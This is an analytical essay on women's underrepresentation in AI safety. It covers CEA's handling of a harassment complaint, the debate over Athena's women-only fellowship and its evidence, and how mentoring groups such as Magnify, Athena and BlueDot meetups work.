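The best-documented case took place at CEA, where Frances Lorenz helped to organise EA Global. Lorenz (2026), in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, recounts that a colleague circulated a document about her in November 2024. Someone had raped her that summer, in an incident unconnected to CEA. The document described the rape, speculated about her mental health and said that the colleague had twice asked her out. He sent it to the personnel department, the chief executive, his own manager and two other colleagues. At least 11 of about 50 employees eventually received it.

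Lorenz learned of the document only because one recipient told her informally. She contacted the Community Health team but, as she understands it, CEA told the team to leave the matter to the personnel staff. She heard nothing for nine months.

Lorenz filed a formal complaint in August 2025. CEA hired outside lawyers, who concluded by October that the document met the definition of harassment. CEA then ordered the two to have no contact, but let the colleague keep working in the same office and attend the conferences Lorenz organised. Ideas for keeping them apart included "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times". Lorenz resigned and appealed to the board.

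The board appointed a second outside investigator, who went further and found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act 2010. He also found that CEA had not taken the reasonable steps the law requires to prevent it. He saw no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and ignored it. Lorenz agrees that they didn't knowingly enable it, and blames negligence and ignorance.

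After the appeal, CEA began a process that ended in the colleague's resignation. It also hired an experienced personnel manager and adopted a new policy on professional and personal interactions. In a settlement with CEA, Lorenz gave up her legal claims in return for compensation, and CEA agreed not to include a confidentiality clause. The settlement does not add to the investigators' findings about what happened.

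CEA's chief executive apologised publicly and said he was among those whose action or inaction had harmed Lorenz. He explained that the personnel department had received the document as a complaint about a colleague's behaviour. CEA had a duty to keep such complaints confidential and to protect the people who made them from retaliation. Staff had focused on the complaint and failed to investigate the rest of the document.

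Lorenz replied that a document sent to so many people was hardly a confidential complaint. She thought CEA should have dealt with the complaint and the description of the rape separately. One commenter thought the personnel staff had been right to show the document to the lawyers and the chief operating officer, who would have to judge whether it was harassment. Even if that's right, the people who could have started an investigation had the document for months and didn't start one.

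### The call for reports from AI safety

In October 2026 Lorenz and two other women, Sarah Gokhale and Geetha, began to collect reports of harassment and discrimination, mainly from AI safety. According to *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026), people describe an incident to one of the three in a confidential call. They must have experienced or witnessed it themselves, or have evidence of it. They have to give that organiser their name, but they decide what she may share and can change their minds later.

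The organisers want to use the reports to draw up recommendations. They also plan to ask funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy to require minimum standards from the organisations they support. The project has no funding and is independent of the three women's employers.

Gokhale says she witnesses sexual harassment and discrimination in AI safety every week. She used to work at CEA too, and left because of how it handled Lorenz's complaint, so at least two women left CEA over the same case. Both still work in the field, Lorenz at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and Gokhale at Coefficient Giving.

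The reports may reveal mistakes that many organisations make in handling complaints. They won't show how common harassment is, because women who have experienced it have more reason to call than women who haven't. A small number of reports would also be hard to interpret, since some women may be afraid to come forward.

That fear exists in the wider technology industry. *Private List Warns Woman of "Over a Hundred" Allegedly Predatory Men* (Landymore, 2026) summarises press reports of alleged sexual abuse in Silicon Valley. One woman worried that if she sought justice and lost, she would be "blacklisted from every investor in town". These reports are about start-ups and investors, so they are weak evidence of how AI safety organisations behave. But a newcomer to AI safety who needs references from a few senior people has a similar reason to keep quiet.

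### Who could remove these obstacles

A women's group can help most with isolation. It can provide company for someone who is the only woman on her team, and introduce her to senior women at other organisations. If it finds her a mentor, she also has less to lose by turning down a man who asks her out. However, evening meetings take up more of her time, and the London women were already short of time. Meetups at a conference she is attending anyway avoid most of this problem. CEA has held such meetups for women and non-binary people at EA Global for years, and attendees often name them as a highlight.

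Event organisers can change how the wider community meets. One local organiser stopped holding pub socials after reading suggestions for attracting more women, and gradually moved to events with more discussion. Participants in Rotterdam suggested training facilitators to stop a few people from dominating a debate. Fellowships and conferences can set rules for mentors and exclude people who break them.

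A group can advise and support a woman who has a complaint against a colleague. Two friends spent hours teaching Lorenz about British law and helping her write emails, and a group could do the same for women without such friends. But only her employer can investigate the colleague, move him to another office or dismiss him.

Funders can influence employers, including many small organisations that CEA has no authority over. Written policies alone may not achieve much, though. According to Lorenz, CEA's own policy already required managers to act on suspected harassment or face disciplinary action. A funder that only checked for a policy would have been satisfied. It would have learned more by asking how CEA had handled its most recent complaints, and it could have insisted that staff be able to report to someone outside the organisation.

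## What are the arguments for separate groups, and do they hold?

Supporters of women's groups in AI safety give four arguments, based on talent, fairness, better ideas and better policy. The argument from talent is the most convincing, but it justifies a group only if the group changes who enters the field or who stays. All four arguments came up in late 2023, when Athena announced its mentoring programme for women in technical alignment research and EA Forum readers debated whether it was a good idea.

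The arguments have the same conclusion, that the field should support women's groups, but different premises:

- Talent: AI safety needs every able person it can get. It loses some able women because of obstacles that men rarely face. A women's group would bring in or keep some of them.
- Fairness: Equally able people should have an equal chance of a career in the field. Women have a worse chance than equally able men. A women's group would make up some of the difference.
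- Ideas: Teams of men and women do better research than teams of one gender. Many AI safety teams are all or nearly all male. A women's group would lead to more mixed teams.
- Policy: Experts on AI help to shape laws that affect everyone. Their advice is better when they come from varied backgrounds. A women's group would add women to the pool of experts.

### The studies in Athena's announcement

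Athena (2023) said the culture of alignment can seem unwelcoming to women at first. The obstacles listed in the announcement included bias, family obligations, isolation and unwanted romantic approaches by colleagues. It cited two academic papers on all-women settings, a magazine article about women in science, and a quotation from Oxfam about women in parliament. The highest-voted comment was by Larks, who looked up these sources and concluded that they had "very little scientific merit".

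The two papers are important because they concern separation itself. If women do as well in mixed programmes as in separate ones, Athena could have admitted people of any gender and advertised more to women.

Cox and Fisher (2008), in *A Qualitative Investigation of an All-Female Group in a Software Engineering Course*, studied one group of women doing a course project. According to Athena's summary, the women reported more enjoyment, support and comfort, and did better than the all-male groups. Larks objected that there were only seven students, that they weren't randomly assigned to groups, and that the researcher took an active part. With a single group, one very good student could explain the result. The study can suggest why some women might enjoy working together, but it can't show that separation improves their work.

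In *From marginality to legitimate peripherality* (2008), Kahveci, Southerland and Gilmer followed a college programme for women in science, mathematics and engineering in the south-eastern United States for two and a half academic years. They observed and interviewed three participants in depth, and surveyed and interviewed others. They concluded that the programme had great potential to help women become full members of scientific communities, and that such programmes cost fairly little.

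According to Larks, the study had a sample of 74, and its main positive result was that participants liked the programme and said it made them more likely to do science. There was no control group, and women who join a science programme are presumably already keen on science, so this could be a selection effect. The only change of subject Larks found in the paper was from biology to exercise physiology, which is little evidence that the programme drew women into core science.

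More recent research on computing students doesn't fill the gap. Westh, Inie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 138 students who worked on programming projects in groups of either three men or one woman and two men. Many of the women lacked confidence early in the project. But the study had no all-women groups, so we can't tell whether the women would have felt more confident in one.

Claire Short, Athena's founder, replied that she regretted emphasising the papers. She said she had based the programme mainly on recent interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism, which revealed recurring problems, and had meant the papers only as a supplement. She added that a lack of large studies doesn't mean the problems don't exist.

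Her interviews are probably better evidence about alignment than a study of American undergraduates. But the announcement hadn't mentioned them, so readers didn't know how many women she had spoken to or what she had asked. Interviews can also identify a problem without showing that a mentoring programme would solve it.

### Does the field need everyone it can get?

A commenter named Lewis suggested a simpler argument for Athena: "we need everyone we can get". If many suitable people feel unable to work on AI safety because of their gender, that is a big problem even for someone who doesn't value diversity and doubts that mixed teams have better ideas. This argument doesn't depend on any of the four sources.

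Several people who rejected the studies accepted this argument. The alignment researcher whose would-be mentors kept asking her out agreed with Larks about the studies but thought Athena deserved some resources because it could help the field recruit and keep promising researchers. Another commenter doubted that gender diversity improves research ideas but supported Athena for the same reason as Lewis. Larks, too, would not have objected if Athena had said only that some women like women-only programmes and that offering one would help with recruitment.

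The first premise is false if taken literally, though. Programmes such as MATS turn away most applicants because supervisors are scarce, so one more good applicant usually takes a place that would have gone to someone else.

The field can still gain when stronger candidates replace weaker ones. Suppose that a fellowship has 100 places, and that 20 women who would have been among the best 100 candidates never apply. Their places go to 20 weaker candidates. If the women do apply, the fellowship has the same number of fellows, but 20 of them are better. The gain depends on how much better they are than the people they replace. It is small if the fellowship has hundreds of nearly equal candidates, but could be large if a few exceptional researchers do most of the important work.

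The talent argument is stronger for retention than for recruitment. When a woman leaves after five years, the field loses her research and the experience that newcomers need in a supervisor. If she would have supervised two people a year for the next five years, it also loses ten supervised projects. A group that persuades one such woman to stay may do more good than one that attracts ten more applicants to a fellowship that is already full.

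The second premise is plausible. Some women have described how harassment or the loss of possible mentors held back their careers, and some people have probably left for such reasons, though nobody knows how many.

The remaining premise is that a women's group would bring in or keep some of these women. If ten women complete a fellowship and eight find research jobs, but seven would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship has added one researcher. If its mentors would otherwise have supervised people in an open programme, some of those people have lost a place, and the field may have gained nothing. The result is better if the fellowship recruits mentors who wouldn't otherwise have taken anyone on.

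The fellowship also has to achieve something that an open programme couldn't. One commenter on Athena's announcement wrote that they had been looking for exactly this sort of opportunity and were excited to apply. That shows some demand, but the same person might have been just as happy to apply to an open programme. It would be stronger evidence if many of Athena's applicants had never applied to one.

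### Are women shut out?

The fairness argument depends on whether women have a worse chance than equally able men. One commenter thought there was strong evidence that male-dominated workplaces exclude women. A critic of "demographic favouritism" disagreed and cited a large review of research on universities.

In *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science* (2023), Kahn, Ceci and Williams reviewed evidence from 2000 to 2020 on tenure-track posts, the university jobs that can lead to a permanent professorship. They spent nearly five years on this "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers who disagree examine the evidence together. Ceci and Williams had often argued against claims of bias, while Kahn had a history of revealing gender inequities, according to Inside Higher Ed.

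| Area | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Women had an advantage over comparable men |
| Grants | Equal treatment in the United States |
| Journal acceptances | Equal treatment |
| Recommendation letters | Equal treatment |
| Teaching ratings | Bias against women |
| Salary | Bias against women, who earned 3.6% less after adjustment for rank, field and other factors |

The critic concluded that, at least in academia, male-dominated sciences on balance excluded men rather than women. An opponent called this close to cherry-picking, because the review had found equal treatment in three areas, an advantage for women in one and an advantage for men in two. The opponent also said the critic had ignored sexual harassment. The critic agreed that harassment was a problem, but replied that hiring was the relevant area for a claim about exclusion from jobs.

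The critic had the stronger argument on hiring. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, women with new doctorates were generally more likely than men to get tenure-track jobs in mathematical fields, including computer science. But women were less likely to apply, often because they had children or planned to.

Ceci and Williams, who co-wrote the review, have since made the case more forcefully in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* (2026). They count seven published experiments in which academics judged made-up applicants who were identical except for gender. The academics preferred the woman in all but the oldest and smallest experiment, from 1999.

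Ceci and Williams also cite an audit of computer science hiring in North America, published in 2003. Women applied for 6 posts and received 0.55 offers per application, while men applied for 25 and received 0.19. This large gap may not reflect a preference for women, because the auditors said that women were much more selective about where they applied. Someone who applies only for posts that suit her well should get more offers per application even from an employer who ignores gender. Men still received more offers in total, between four and five each compared with about three for women.

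The experiments avoid this problem because the applicants are identical, but their design is controversial too. WISELI's *Commentary & Media Coverage*, a web page from a University of Wisconsin institute, collects responses to an experiment by Williams and Ceci in which academics preferred women by two to one. Some scholars asked whether the experiment's setup caused the result. In a follow-up described in the editorial *Underrepresentation of Women in Science*, the women's advantage vanished when the male finalist was slightly stronger. So academics may use gender mainly to choose between candidates they consider equally good.

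In 2023 the critic hadn't seen any evidence on hiring by companies, but *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023) provides some. It combines 85 field experiments spanning 44 years and 361,645 job applications. Employers used to favour men for typically male jobs and for gender-balanced ones. Since 2009 that bias has disappeared and may have reversed slightly. Bias against men who apply for typically female jobs has not declined.

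These results make it less likely that AI safety employers reject women because they are women. So do MATS's figures, which show similar pass rates for men and women. But AI safety organisations rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues and fill some jobs without advertising them. An experiment with formal applications can't detect a disadvantage that arises earlier, when a woman is looking for a supervisor who could later recommend her.

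Harassment could put women at a disadvantage even if every employer hired fairly. The opponent who raised this point argued that a large gender imbalance makes harassment worse, because there are more possible harassers for each woman. Suppose that one man in fifty harasses women, and that each of them harasses three women a year. In a community of 450 men and 50 women, nine men would cause 27 incidents, or more than one for every two women. In a community of 250 men and 250 women, five men would cause 15 incidents, or one for every 17 women. The average woman in the first community faces nine times the risk, even though the men there are no more likely to harass.

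The fairness argument is therefore fairly weak when it is about biased hiring, and stronger when it is about harassment and worse access to mentors. The stronger version supports groups that provide mentors or help women deal with harassment. General networking evenings do less to help with either problem.

Such groups also face a fairness objection. A man from a small town who knows nobody in AI safety may need a mentor far more than a woman whose friends already work in the field, yet a women's programme would admit only her. Supporters can answer that he can still apply to BlueDot, MATS and every other open programme. That answer is reasonable as long as women's programmes are a small part of what is available, but it would be less convincing if they used many of the field's few mentors.

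Preferring people without contacts, whatever their gender, would address the lack of contacts more directly. But it wouldn't help a well-connected woman whose possible supervisors keep asking her out. The Association for Psychological Science also describes a commentary on the review by the economist Anne Preston. She accepted much of the good news about equal treatment but still recommended more formal mentoring and more flexible careers, though she didn't say the mentoring had to be for women only.

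### Do mixed teams have better ideas?

Athena's announcement claimed that diverse teams produce more innovative solutions. Its source for the benefits of having more women in science was a 2014 *National Geographic* article that described male researchers who had overlooked women's needs when studying drugs and seat belts. Larks replied that knowledge of women's bodies is of little use for understanding AI systems, which are neither male nor female.

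*Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) provides much better evidence than that article. It analysed 6.6 million medical papers published from 2000 to 2019, using software to infer authors' genders from their names. It counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that other papers rarely cite together, and as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited of its year.

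Mixed teams did better on both measures. Among large teams, 48% of mixed teams' papers were novel and 10.2% were high-impact, compared with 44% and 8.9% for teams of one gender. The advantage was greater the more evenly a team was split between men and women, and it held whether a man or a woman led the team. Mixed teams did better on novelty in 43 of 45 branches of medicine and on citations in 30.

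This is a correlation, and Yang and colleagues call their study noncausal. An ambitious project that spans several specialities may need collaborators from many places and so end up with both men and women. Its breadth could explain both the mixed team and the unusual references. Mixed teams did have more varied expertise, wider networks and members from more countries. When the researchers took these differences into account, the advantage usually shrank but didn't disappear. They also controlled for stable differences between scientists, so better scientists joining mixed teams doesn't fully explain the result. But the same scientist can have good and bad projects, and may attract a wider range of people to the good ones.

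Medicine is also a field in which women may notice questions that men miss, because half the patients are women. Yang and colleagues found a similar average advantage in a preliminary analysis of all the sciences, but that average may not apply to AI alignment. Citations are also an imperfect measure of success in alignment, since a much-cited paper may do little to make AI safer.

Research on teams in general gives less reason for optimism. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found only weak average effects of diversity. Its own meta-analysis covers hundreds of studies from around the world. According to Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive*, the results contradict both the claim that diversity always improves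 performance and the claim that it is inherently harmful.

Even if mixed teams are better, a women-only research team isn't mixed. In the medical data, all-women teams belonged to the group that did worse. So the ideas argument can support a women's fellowship only if its fellows later join teams that would otherwise have been all or mostly male. Athena planned for this and promised to help its participants find jobs and grants after the programme.

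Whether a researcher's background helps also depends on the type of research, according to the alignment researcher who supported Athena. She placed the field's topics on a spectrum from "fundamental" to "applied". The fundamental end included interpretability, decision theory and the science of deep learning, which are about how to understand and control AI behaviour at all. She didn't think background made any difference to that work, but she thought it could help a great deal with applied questions about how AI affects real people.

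One of her applied examples was training a model on human feedback when raters have different preferences. Suppose they disagree about whether an answer is a harmless joke or an insult to women. A team of men might average out the disagreement as random error, while a woman might suspect that male and female raters are reacting to different things. The team could also find this out by comparing men's and women's ratings, but someone has to think of it. By contrast, it is hard to see how gender would help anyone work out which part of a neural network detects the end of a sentence.

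Another commenter thought the benefit might come from academic background, since women more often study biology or psychology and men computer science. The commenter cited PIBBSS, a fellowship that seemed to have more varied participants than other programmes. A critic agreed, but said that Athena should then favour applicants from those fields. Athena did encourage people with non-traditional backgrounds to apply. But a programme that wants psychologists can recruit them regardless of gender, so this version of the ideas argument doesn't justify a women-only group.

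### Does policy need more women?

Athena argued that governments will rely on AI experts when they make laws, and that if all the experts are of one type, the laws will reflect that. To support this, the announcement quoted Oxfam's claim that parliaments with enough women pass more laws that benefit women, children and families. Larks noted that the web page gave no links to the research behind the claim.

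Even if the claim is true, it concerns members of parliament, who vote on laws and are supposed to represent the public. A technical adviser has a different job. If a minister asks whether a safety test can detect a dangerous ability, the correct answer doesn't depend on the adviser's gender.

An adviser's experience may matter more in deciding which dangers deserve attention. For example, a woman who has dealt with sexual deepfakes of herself may see gaps in a draft law that others miss. The argument is weaker for human extinction, which would kill men and women alike. But people can disagree about how much risk to accept in return for faster medical progress or economic growth, and a narrow group of advisers might mistake its own preference for everyone's.

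This argument fits a policy fellowship better than a technical programme like Athena, although some technical researchers later advise governments. Any benefit would also come slowly, because a newcomer may need many years to become someone ministers consult. A government that wants women's views on AI sooner can consult women's organisations or appoint women who are already experts.

### Setting a standard in advance

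Short wanted people to judge Athena by its results. A commenter asked whether she would register in advance what would count as success or failure, perhaps with a market on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. The critic who had cited the review of universities thought non-profits in general should commit to outcomes this way.

It was a good suggestion, because almost any programme can find some sign of success afterwards. If few participants get jobs, it can point to their satisfaction or their new friends. But a bet on whether half of the participants will have research jobs within a year wouldn't measure how much Athena improved their chances. A comparison with women who narrowly missed a place would come closer. Even then, if eight out of ten participants and five out of ten of the other women found jobs, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a small programme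 would have to combine several years' results.

### Did the criticism put women off?

One woman wrote that the discussion had discouraged her. She accepted that people should point out weak evidence, but objected to the long comments about how wrong the claims were and to the challenge to bet on success. She said that reading them would put her off starting a project in AI safety or effective altruism. She added that much AI safety work relies on forum posts and papers that haven't been peer-reviewed, and asked readers to give Athena the benefit of the doubt.

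Her comment had a score of −10 at one point, and she later deactivated her account. One reader said they had downvoted it because it treated good evidence and requests for results as bad. This reader argued that people on the forum normally welcome detailed evidence and object to correct criticism only on this subject. They thought many others kept quiet for fear of being called bigots. Another commenter replied that each side could see itself as a persecuted minority, but thought it was harder on this forum to argue for diversity than against it.

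The critics were right about the studies, and Short conceded that she had given them too much weight. If supporters had left weak evidence unchallenged, women might have spent months in programmes that didn't help them. But accurate criticism can still drive people away, especially if women's programmes get more of it than others. Someone could check whether they do by comparing the replies to Athena with those to new mixed programmes that made equally weak claims, but no one seems to have done so.

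The tone is easier to change than the standard of evidence. One reader voted for Larks's critique and called it correct, but also thought Athena was worthwhile and was glad it was happening. This comment did not weaken the critique, and a woman thinking of applying could see from it that someone who doubted the studies still wanted her in the field.

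## How do the existing groups work, and what have they achieved?

Groups for women in and around AI safety offer anything from an evening of seven-minute conversations to ten weeks of supervised research. Participants generally like them, and some say mentoring changed their career plans. But no group seems to have compared its members with similar women who didn't join, so the groups' effect on members' careers is largely unknown.

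### Magnify Mentoring

Magnify Mentoring is the oldest of these groups and the largest mentoring scheme. *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA* (Wise, 2025) traces it to a discussion at an EA Global meetup for women and non-binary people. Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn and Catherine Low started it in 2019 under the name WANBAM. Volunteers ran it at first, and it gained one full-time employee in 2020.

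In the 2019 EA Survey, personal contact was by far the most important factor in keeping people involved, and women were twice as likely as men to name a lack of diversity or welcome as a barrier. WANBAM set out to provide that contact through mentoring. It covers any career that effective altruists consider valuable, including work on animal welfare, so only some of its mentees are interested in AI.

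Applicants describe their goals on a form, and staff sometimes follow up with a short call. Staff then look for a mentor with a suitable career, the right skills and enough time, and send that person the application. If the mentor agrees, the mentor and applicant have a first meeting, then each fills in a short form about whether the match is suitable. They continue only if both want to. In June 2024, Mecrow-Flynn wrote in *KMF's Quick takes* (KMF, 2023) that matching normally took four to six weeks.

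Each mentoring pair meets about once a month for six months. Meetings originally lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and more recent calls for applications list 60 to 90. Staff provide an optional sheet with discussion points for six meetings, and in the early rounds they checked in with the pairs every month. These check-ins matter for safety as well as quality, because a mentee at Magnify can report a mentor who starts asking her out to a member of staff who already expects to hear from her. A woman with an informal mentor usually has nobody to tell.

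Besides the mentoring pairs, Magnify ran six icebreaker events per round in its first two years, as well as a Slack workspace (private chat channels) and a course on confidence and negotiation. Applicants to the third round most often asked for training on impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud despite real ability, so staff prepared a course on that too. People who didn't get a mentor could sometimes have a single call with the team.

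The referral service is closer to what AI safety employers want. Organisations looking for a wider range of candidates can ask Magnify for names, and its staff encourage promising people to apply and support them through it. A referral from Magnify probably carries less weight than one from a research supervisor, because staff have read a candidate's application and heard from her mentor but haven't seen her do the job. It can still lead an employer with hundreds of CVs to read hers more closely.

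### How to read Magnify's ratings

At the end of each round, mentees and mentors rate statements such as "I recommend being a mentee with WANBAM" on a scale up to 10. The averages for the first three rounds were high, and they rose:

| Round | Mentees recommend it | Mentors recommend it | Mentees call the match good | Mentors call the match good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 to May 2020 | 8.84 | 7.9 | not asked | not asked |
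| July 2020 to January 2021 | 9.22 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| February to August 2021 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

The scores are most useful to the people who run the scheme. In the second round, mentors rated their matches one point lower than mentees did, which suggests that some mentors had met people they couldn't help much. By the third round, the gap had almost closed. Staff had begun to hold sessions where mentors shared advice, which may have helped. Or the least satisfied mentors may have quit, which would raise the average even if nothing else had changed.

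The scores may be too high because some people don't answer. Suppose 100 mentees start a round, and the 60 who fill in the final form give an average score of 9.3. If the other 40 lost touch with their mentors and would have given a 6, the true average is about 8, which is still decent even though the programme failed many of its mentees.

Even a complete set of ratings wouldn't measure the effect on careers. A mentor who spares someone two years of failed applications, by telling her that she has little chance of a research job, may get a 5. A kind and encouraging mentor may get a 10 from a woman who then does exactly what she had already planned. Enjoyment does have some value, because a woman who feels less alone in the movement may stay longer. But participants fill in the forms when the six months end, which is too early to show whether they stay.

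### What became of the mentees

WANBAM arranged mentoring for over 300 people in more than 30 countries in its first two years. According to the EA Forum's page on the organisation, the number is over 400. In an EA Forum post of July 2025, Magnify reported that it had 203 mentees from 51 countries and 210 mentors from 39 in 2024–25. The mentees who answered a survey reported 24 changes of plan and 10 "accelerations", presumably cases in which someone moved faster along a path they had already chosen. Magnify also counted five cases in which it had helped another organisation by mentoring its leader.

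Those 24 changes amount to 12% of the 203 mentees. The true share could be higher, because mentees who didn't answer the survey may have changed their plans too. The share among those who answered could be much higher. For example, it would be 40% if only 60 replied.

The number of changes Magnify caused is harder to estimate. People apply for a mentor when they are already thinking about their careers, and Magnify prefers applicants who know what they want from a mentor, so many of them would have changed direction within six months anyway. If half of the 24 would have done so, Magnify caused 12 changes, or about one for every 17 mentees. A change of plan also may not lead to a new job, and the new plan may be worse than the old one.

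The figures are even less informative about women in AI safety, because Magnify doesn't break them down by gender or field and now runs some rounds for underrepresented groups of all genders. A woman who moved into AI governance and a man who moved into global health would count equally as a change of plan.

The average mentee rating was 8.87 for all rounds and 9.13 for the latest. If "all rounds" goes back to 2019, some rounds after 2021 must have scored noticeably lower than the second and third, so the ratings did not keep rising steadily after their early increase. Lower scores would not be surprising, because the scheme had grown and begun to admit different people.

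### Who pays for Magnify

In its first two years or so, WANBAM raised $182,000. Effective Altruism Funds provided $127,000 of this, most of it through its Infrastructure Fund, and private donors gave the rest. WANBAM had more than 300 mentees, so it raised at most about $600 for each. It may have spent less than that per mentee, because some of the money may have been left over.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, later recommended a grant of $320,000 over two years for general support. That is $160,000 a year, or about $800 per mentee if it covered the whole budget in a year with 200 mentees. Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on growing the effective altruism community, not specifically to bring more women into AI safety.

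A listing on a donation site is weaker evidence of a programme's promise than a grant. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate a share of their income, includes Magnify among the programmes it supports. It considers the approach reasonably promising, but it has no further information on cost-effectiveness and doesn't evaluate individual charities itself.

### Athena's first fellows

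Athena supports far fewer people than Magnify does, but gives each of them much more. Its founder, Claire Short, had been a MATS fellow and an operations manager at the Atlas Fellowship in Berkeley. For the first round, in early 2024, Athena looked for women and people of other marginalised genders with some experience of research or technical work in industry. Applicants completed a form and an interview with Short and an AI safety researcher, and some also had an interview with a possible mentor.

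The round began with a week in Oxford, followed by two months of remote research. Short planned an hour a week with a mentor, weekly research talks and workshops on research methods, according to her funding request on Manifund, a website where donors can support individual projects. Athena also offered access to specialists who could help fellows "debug culture and productivity issues". Fellows could get help paying for travel, lodging and computing, and afterwards help finding a paid or unpaid place in a research group.

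Athena asked mentors to meet their fellow every week or two, comment on her research question, methods and results, and introduce her to other people if that would help the project. After two months, a mentor can tell an employer whether a fellow noticed her own mistakes and what she did when an experiment failed.

Thirteen fellows and 12 mentors took part, and two more people joined only for the retreat. Athena needed almost one mentor per fellow. At an hour a week, a mentor would spend only eight or nine hours in meetings over the two months, so a researcher too busy to supervise a full-time fellow might still manage it. Athena added to the field's supply of supervision if most of the 12 would not otherwise have supervised anyone, but nobody seems to have asked them whether that was the case.

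### Neel Nanda's question

When Short sought money for a second round, she reported that past participants had gone on to MATS and other AI safety programmes. Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asked her on Manifund what evidence she had that the first round had gone well. He particularly wanted to know how much difference it had made, since participants who went on to MATS might have got in without it.

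Short replied that she had surveyed participants before, during and after the programme and that the responses were positive overall. She hadn't asked about counterfactual value directly and wasn't sure that doing so was the best way to study it. The closest question was whether enrolling in Athena "will offer distinctive advantages or methods" for entering the field that fellows couldn't find elsewhere. Ten of the 12 people who answered said yes, one said "to some extent", and one thought Athena was good but that other fellowships were too.

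This is an encouraging sign of demand. The fellows had presumably heard of other programmes, and most thought Athena gave them something different, so it may not have been just a smaller version of MATS.

However, the question is in the future tense. Short didn't say which of the three surveys it came from, but it reads like a question asked at the start. If so, ten of 12 expected an advantage, which is unsurprising among people who had just chosen to enrol. The wording also encourages agreement because it mentions only advantages. And a programme can be unique without changing its members' careers. A fellow may value a week in Oxford among women, which no other programme offered, and still get the same job she would have got without it.

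MATS's own figures illustrate Nanda's point about MATS. About 8% of the women who applied to its recent rounds passed, so 13 typical female applicants would produce about one success. Athena's fellows were stronger than typical applicants, because they had research or industry experience and had already passed at least one interview with an AI safety researcher. Two or three of them might have got into MATS without Athena, so three successes would look impressive beside the 8% rate but wouldn't show that Athena had helped. Short didn't say how many fellows went on to MATS.

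Placements are still better evidence than ratings in one respect, because MATS's mentors decide whom to admit and have no reason to flatter Athena. A fellow's admission shows that she met their standards when she applied, but not whether she reached that level during Athena.

The most direct claim about counterfactual effect is in Athena's *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women*, which quotes Adrià Alonso, a mentor in 2024, as writing that the programme brings in some competent researchers who "otherwise may not have" joined the field. As a mentor, he could judge their competence better than most, but it is harder for him to know whether they would have found another way in. Organisations also tend to choose favourable quotations for their websites. One fellow quoted there felt much more confident about applying for jobs and thought she had made lasting connections. Another was pleased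 to meet people who had come to AI safety from outside effective altruism.

Short told Nanda that she was working on a retrospective and would share it with interested funders. It doesn't seem to be public.

### Did Athena continue?

Short hoped to run the second round in January or February 2025 and to include governance research as well as technical work. That would have made Athena useful to more women, since women who apply to MATS lean towards governance. But she wrote in her request that nobody had yet funded the second round, and her Manifund account records a single project donation of $8,000 for it, compared with $20,000 for the first.

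The next call for applications, with a deadline of 25 August 2025, again covered only technical research, according to *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*. Athena's website gives dates of 14 October to 22 December, presumably for this round, with the retreat in November. Moving the retreat to the middle lets fellows discuss results instead of only plans, but they have to start work before they have met one another.

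On its website, Athena asks for at least 20 hours a week, or 200 hours over the ten weeks. That leaves room for a part-time job but would be hard to combine with full-time work, especially for a woman with children. Athena's descriptions mention help with travel, lodging and computing but no wage, while MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month. A woman who can't afford to live on part-time pay for ten weeks may therefore find MATS easier to attend, if she is admitted.

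There seem to be no published results from Athena's autumn 2025 round and no call for 2026, and it isn't clear that the 2025 round took place. Athena's only founder organised the whole first round, so the programme could easily have stopped because of one person's circumstances or a missing grant, whatever its merits.

### Learning to forecast AI

In summer 2023, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a mentorship programme for women, non-binary people and trans people of all genders. It was open to people over the age of 21 with any level of experience. Epoch AI (2023) planned for mentees to work in pairs, so that each would have a peer as well as a mentor. Mecrow-Flynn advised on the programme, and three people from each organisation served as mentors.

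The pairs were to produce original research on AI forecasting, such as a study of how much text language models can take in at once or an estimate of how much computing power large AI companies have. The programme ran from 3 July to 1 September and required at least ten hours a week, including one meeting with the mentor and another with all the participants. It was free and entirely online, and mentees could get $1,000 on request.

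Ten hours a week fits around a job much better than Athena's 20. The payment works out at about $11 an hour, which is too little to live on in London or Berkeley but could cover childcare during the meetings. Working in pairs also lets each mentor help more people, because one meeting serves two. But a mentor may find it harder to tell an employer which of the two had the good ideas.

### A meetup in two hours

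A meetup can reach more women than a fellowship with far less work. BlueDot Impact has published a guide to organising one for graduates of its courses, and claims that planning takes less than two hours. More than 30 women came to each of BlueDot's five previous events for women in AI safety, and they asked for more at the end of every one. The guide's author had once felt daunted by the idea and unsure that women would want to come, but she changed her mind after attending an evening hosted by Monika Jotautaitė, one of the organisers in London.

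BlueDot recommends two formats. In the first, "speed friending", people talk in pairs for seven minutes, take a minute to exchange contact details and then change partners. After six to eight rounds, everyone mingles. Eight rounds with 30 women produce 120 conversations in about an hour, and nobody has to walk up to a group of strangers. BlueDot Impact's *Women in AI Safety* describes a year-end version in London where participants also chose a theme for their conversations. The organisers of a later London evening matched people to tables by interest, according to BlueDot Impact's *WAIS*.

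The second format is a 20-minute talk and 20 minutes of questions, followed by a social. A talk gives people a reason to come and something to discuss afterwards. Many women in EA London skipped evenings of drinks. Women who would do the same may come to a talk and then stay for the social.

BlueDot thinks women will find it easier to turn up and to stay in the field if they can meet others on similar paths and hear from women who are further along. The author admits that she doesn't know why there are so few women in AI safety. Five events in a row drew 30 guests each, which is good evidence that women in London want such evenings. The total could be anywhere from 30 women who came every time to 150 who each came once. Reaching more women would be better for recruitment, but having the same women return might be better for retention, because repeated meetings give friendships time to form.

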